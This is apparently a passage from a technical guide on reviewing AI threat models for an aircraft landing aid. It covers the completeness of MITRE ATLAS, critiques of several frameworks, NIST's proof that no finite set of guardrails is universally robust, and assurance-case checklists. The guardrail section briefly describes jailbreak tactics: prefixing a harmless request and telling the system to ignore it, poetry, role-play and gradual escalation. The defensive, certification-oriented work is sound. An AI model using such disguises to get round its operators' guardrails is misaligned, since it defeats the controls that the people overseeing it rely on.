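A threat model can consider every technique and still miss attacks, because attackers combine techniques. The 101 techniques in the July 2026 release of ATLAS can form 999,900 ordered sequences of three. Most of these make no sense, but a team that reviews the entries one at a time will examine none of them. The landing aid's most awkward hazard, in which a false satellite position removes the camera's correct guidance, was found by studying the design and had no close match in ATLAS.

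Analysts usually reject most of the listed techniques as irrelevant. A reviewer should read all of the rejections, because a sample can easily miss the mistakes. If a team rejected 80 techniques, four of them wrongly, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 30 raises the chance to 85%. Reading short explanations for all 80 rejections would probably take an afternoon.

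To test a rating, the reviewer can ask which single fact would change it. The rating for the landing aid's corrupted flight data, for example, depends on who can upload recordings. Such a rating is acceptable if the team has written the fact down and someone monitors it for changes. The reviewer can also have a second team rate a few scenarios without seeing the original ratings. Large differences would show that the rating scale is too vague. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scale is clear, since both teams may have taken their ratings from the same maturity grade.

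Statistical limits from tests need similar care. The 5% limit on the miss rate of the landing aid's checks applies only to false recordings made the way the testers made their 60, and an attacker who learns how the checks work will make false recordings differently. Adaptive testing reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the attacker may have years to find a method the testers did not try.

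An aircraft's years in service are the hardest part of the argument. At its present monthly rate, MITRE will publish 360 releases of ATLAS over a 30-year service life. An analyst who used the catalogue before March 2025 would not have found Physical Countermeasures, now one of the most relevant entries for a landing camera.

MITRE can also restore entries it has withdrawn. In version 20 of ATT&CK, it restored the mobile-device technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11. A team that stopped considering this technique when MITRE withdrew it should now reconsider it for pilots' tablets.

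### Evidence on completeness

Tidjon and Khomh (2022) tested the completeness of ATLAS in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, which studies 89 attack scenarios. They list 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 13 from research papers, which adds up to only 88. They identified the attackers' tactics and techniques, and the types of model and stages of development targeted. They then used the scenarios from outside ATLAS to look for threats that it did not document.

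They found some and proposed additions to the catalogue. They also examined 854 machine-learning software repositories for known vulnerabilities. The most common were denial of service and buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allocated memory. Both are ordinary software problems, so a team that looked only for attacks specific to learned models would miss them.

The gaps from 2022 may no longer exist, because ATLAS has grown a lot since then. The AI Incident Database also includes accidents that no attacker caused, so the result depends partly on which reports the researchers counted as attacks. The study is still good evidence that a respected catalogue can omit attacks that other public sources already describe.

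In a December 2025 follow-up, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues identified 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used a system of language-model agents to extract attack methods, vulnerabilities and development stages from more than 300 articles. Because most of the threats come from research papers, a reviewer can learn more from the follow-up about what researchers can do than about what criminals have done.

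The threats that Foundjem and colleagues describe as missing from ATLAS include:

- stealing commercial language models by querying them;
- recovering training data that a model has memorised in its parameters;
- using a model's own preferences between answers to improve an attack step by step, which can produce both text-only jailbreaks and adversarial examples that combine text and images.

Some of these depend on how finely one divides the subject. ATLAS already has a general technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, for extracting models and data through queries, so theft from a commercial language model could count as a new example of it. The automated classification also needs checking, because the paper lists GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images.

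The list adds little for the landing aid, because the network takes no text as input and outputs no preferences. The study also names poisoning of federated learning as a dominant method, but the manufacturer does not use federated learning to train the network. A reviewer should therefore be careful with a claim that ATLAS is "incomplete", because the missing entries may be irrelevant to the product under review.

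The number of case studies about physical systems would be more informative, but CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives only a total, 57 in release 2026.05, and does not divide it by industry. Its examples are evasion of malware detectors, an exercise against a Microsoft cloud service, the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and prompt injection. A large total is poor support for a claim about aircraft if almost none of the cases involve physical systems. An applicant who cites the case studies as evidence should therefore list those that concern vehicles, aircraft, medical devices or industrial control, and give the release number.

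MITRE's tools for rehearsing attacks have a similar emphasis. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has begun to write playbooks for imitating attackers, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots, so an aircraft team will have to design its own tests for a camera.

A reviewer can also estimate completeness for one particular system by having two teams list attack scenarios independently. If the first team finds *a* scenarios, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

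N = a × b ÷ m.

If two teams look for attack scenarios independently, the total number of scenarios can be estimated by multiplying the number each team finds and dividing by the number they have in common. Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations. If the teams find 20 and 15 scenarios, with 12 in common, the estimate is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams worked from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, because they would tend to find the same attacks and overlook the same ones. It is better for one team to start from the catalogue and the other from the system's hazards.

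### Criticisms of ATLAS

Critics can reasonably object that ATLAS omits attacks nobody has reported. According to CyberDefenders, published research or a documented incident supports every technique in the catalogue. If MITRE added hypothetical attacks, analysts would have trouble telling serious threats from speculation. The maturity grades are a sensible compromise, because a designer can read about "Feasible" attacks before any criminal has used them. However, someone could still attack a new kind of aircraft sensor before ATLAS lists the technique.

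ATLAS also leaves out effects on safety. MITRE defines the Impact tactic partly by reference to manipulating "business and operational processes", and the entries do not rate how severely an attack could injure people. MITRE could hardly add such ratings, because the harm depends on how the model is used. The same misread image might mislabel a photo or misdirect an aircraft. The omission is a problem only when an applicant presents a threat model's coverage of ATLAS as evidence about physical harm.

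ATLAS lists mitigations but sets no standard that a safeguard has to meet, so the objection that it prescribes no controls is partly right. A reviewer therefore cannot accept a mitigation's identifier as evidence that the protection is strong enough.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, make a broader criticism. The networking company's researchers argue that existing frameworks each cover only part of the subject, and they rate several of them against their own. Their ratings for ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and Cisco's framework were as follows:

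| Subject | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | Cisco's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | No | Partial | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Yes |
| Several kinds of data, such as images and sound | No | Partial | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Integration of all these | No | Partial | Yes |

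Cisco sells security products and chose the subjects itself, so its perfect score is not surprising. Some of the ratings for ATLAS also look too harsh. MITRE added techniques for AI agents and their tools to ATLAS in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report, and expanded them in 2026. ATLAS also includes Physical Countermeasures, which covers patterns that mislead cameras, and this is hard to reconcile with a plain "no" for images and other data.

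The "partial" ratings for the life cycle and supply chain seem fairer. The landing-aid team found only a loose match in ATLAS for an airline server that delivers an altered model to the airline's own aircraft. Switching to Cisco's framework would not solve the main problem for aviation, because an aircraft manufacturer would still have to supply the hazards and their severity. Chang and colleagues define AI safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values, and their safety categories cover 25 kinds of harmful content.

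### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

A better catalogue would not settle whether any fixed set of safeguards can be enough. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from doing something its operator forbids. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy, had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

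Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev considers a system that accepts text prompts and a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. He treats a guardrail as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a valid proof of it. The main argument assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. It has four steps:

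1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer by putting a harmless request about the weather in front and telling the system to ignore it.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
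3. Write a program that searches through unacceptable prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms this statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. Apart from a fixed part, the program needs only enough space to store *n*, which is about log₂ *n* bits.
4. For a large *n*, this program is shorter than *n* bits. If *n* is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020. By printing *x*, it would contradict the statement that the checker had just confirmed. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them.

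The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev therefore needs a further argument to conclude that every guardrail will let some harmful prompt through. He points out that human language is ambiguous and gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, such as poetry, role-play or gradual escalation over a conversation. This describes chatbots persuasively, but it is not part of the formal proof. A finite filter can stop every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts, although this makes the system useless. The practical conclusion must therefore depend on the system's need to accept a wide range of useful requests.

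Vassilev gives a separate theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Its proof is weaker because, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so the checker correctly does not confirm it. The practical point still holds because nobody could test every prompt. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of just 100 lower-case letters and spaces.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems about what AI cannot do and finds that some are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. It also concludes that logical impossibility results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Aviation regulators, however, do not ask for 100% guarantees, even for random failures. A proof that some successful attack exists does not show what resources it would take, whether anyone would find it, or whether the pilot would notice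 its effect in time.

### What the proof means for certification

Vassilev applies his results to systems containing undesirable information that attackers could extract through prompts. The landing aid accepts images and has no such information, so the theorem does not cover it. Neither a regulator seeking to reject the aid nor a manufacturer seeking to excuse a weak safeguard could rely on the proof. Some learned systems also have few enough inputs to check completely, as Christensen and colleagues did with their simplified collision-avoidance networks. The proof is more relevant to a language-model agent that prepares the manufacturer's training recordings.

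NIST recommends red teams that constantly look for new attacks, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly, rather than a "one and done" approach to security. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This works best against attackers who want money. A state that wants to disrupt air travel may be willing to spend far more than the attack would earn.

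Continuously updating a model is difficult in aviation because each new version needs verification. A hurried correction could introduce an error more dangerous than the attack it was meant to stop. Regulators can still order changes after certification to aircraft already in service, as the FAA did when it required locks on network interfaces in business jets.

A reviewer can deal with this tension by examining the manufacturer's process for responding to new attacks as well as the product. Disabling the landing aid at one airport, for example, needs much less verification than retraining the aid's neural network, so the manufacturer and the regulator should agree in advance which changes need a new approval. Otherwise they may have to decide this during an attack.

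### How a threat model enters an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The threat model provides some of that evidence, and the reviewer needs to see which claim each part of the model supports.

The FAA-sponsored study by Paul and colleagues, which provided some details for the landing aid, is a good place to look for a structure. It uses the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for another route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have all three:

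- **Intent:** the defined behaviour correctly and completely describes what the people who need the system want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the finished system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues wrote one argument for each property. Each has a main claim and a set of premises, and engineers must support every premise with evidence they choose themselves. This freedom makes the arguments adaptable, but a reviewer cannot judge a product by whether its manufacturer has filled in the template.

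Innocuity was the hardest property to apply, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts and trace each one to a requirement. The researchers instead ask engineers to identify every way the learned component could contribute to an unacceptable effect. Engineers must then address each one through requirements on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.

Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network. A flight management computer combines the networks' results and commands the autopilot. Each network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not seen before, so the researchers require the computer to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

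The study barely covers attackers. One requirement is that the training data must include all "known non-adversarial" variations that could affect the output, so an applicant could meet it without considering any adversarial images. The Intent argument is meant to ensure that the development data contains no malicious samples, but the study does not explain how to find them. The study's example of a robustness failure involves ordinary noise and distortion.

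The disagreement rule would also miss a false marking that misled all three networks in the same way. Paul and colleagues require the data for developing the network to be logically independent of the data for approving it, but both could still come from the same upload website.

A threat model could fill these gaps without changing the structure of the arguments. The study defines foreseeable operating conditions as including all known normal and abnormal conditions. If the regulator agrees that false markings are among these conditions, the Correctness argument has to cover them. Documenting the source of each recording could support the premise about malicious samples. Attack scenarios could be added to the list of failure conditions in the Innocuity argument, each with a requirement that addresses it.

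That list has the same completeness problem as an attack catalogue. The researchers acknowledge that for systems in the real world it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition. They mention work by Späth and colleagues that adds *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. Defeaters suit security well because they require the applicant to write down what an attacker might try next. For the landing aid, part of the argument could look like this:

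| Premise | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft install only models the manufacturer has approved | Test aircraft refused all four forbidden packages | Someone steals the signing key | A named executive accepts the remaining risk; the manufacturer can replace the key |
| False recordings cannot cause a dangerous error at one airport | The checks caught the testers' 60 false recordings, and the new version passed its test for each airport | An attacker also supplies the test recordings | The manufacturer tests on approaches flown by its own aircraft |
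| A pilot will notice any error the cross-check misses | Simulator approaches with false markings | An airline starts to use the aid in fog | The engineers reassess severity before the airline may do so |

A reviewer can challenge each row separately. The third row is probably the weakest, because pilots in a simulator may expect something to go wrong and watch the display more carefully than on an ordinary flight.

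### A reviewer's checklist

No single sign is enough to judge a threat model, and a small team working on a low-severity function will have less evidence to present. If a threat model matches several entries in the right-hand column, there is good reason to ask for the underlying work.

| What to examine | Signs of sound work | Signs of box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One can trace a parameter file on the aircraft back to its recordings and labels | The map starts when the finished model arrives |
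| Catalogue | The team gives the release and identifiers, and includes scenarios from other sources | The main evidence is the number of entries considered |
| Rejected attacks | Each has a reason specific to this system and a condition for reconsidering it | Many entries have the same reason, such as "not applicable" |
| Hazards | Every scenario ends in a hazard that safety engineers have confirmed | Scenarios end with "model gives wrong output" |
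| Ratings | Each has a date, its evidence and the fact most likely to change it | Nearly everything is "low", or a score has three decimal places and no explanation |
| Tests | Testers knew the safeguards, and the report includes their budget and the attacks that succeeded | Developers tested their own safeguards with one standard attack |
| Redundancy | The team tested whether one attack affects both channels | The team multiplies failure probabilities without considering an attacker |
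| Effect on the design | Somebody changed a requirement, a connection or a procedure because of the analysis | The team finished the analysis after the design and changed nothing |
| Remaining risk | A named person with authority over the system has accepted it | The analysts or the project manager signed for it |

The reviewer should also ask to see one scenario from the first step to the last test result. A team that did the work can usually explain why it changed its mind. If nobody can explain a rating without reading from the document, the team may have written it after making its decisions.

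Approval should depend on a list of events that reopen the analysis. Each event needs a person who watches for it and a deadline for the first assessment. For the landing aid, a reasonable list would be:

| Event | What to reconsider first |
|---|---|
| MITRE adds, restores or substantially changes a relevant technique, or raises its maturity grade | The rejected attacks, then the ratings that relied on the old entry |
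| Researchers publish an attack on a similar camera, network or navigation receiver | Whether the attack works on the aid, including its safeguards |
| A security agency reports that attackers have become faster or more capable | Scenarios with a low rating because of a difficult network intrusion |
| The manufacturer accepts recordings from new contributors or changes its labelling method | Corrupted flight data |
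| The manufacturer retrains the network, or changes the camera, the input filter or the cross-check | The tests for evasion and for correct guidance that disappears |
| An airline wants to use the aid in worse weather or at a lower height | The severity of every scenario |
| Pilots report a cluster of large corrections or lost guidance at one airport | Whether to disable the aid there while investigators look for an attack |
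| Someone loses a signing key, or a supplier reports a break-in | The models and recordings that passed through the affected systems |
| A year passes without any of these events | Whether the people responsible were still watching for them |
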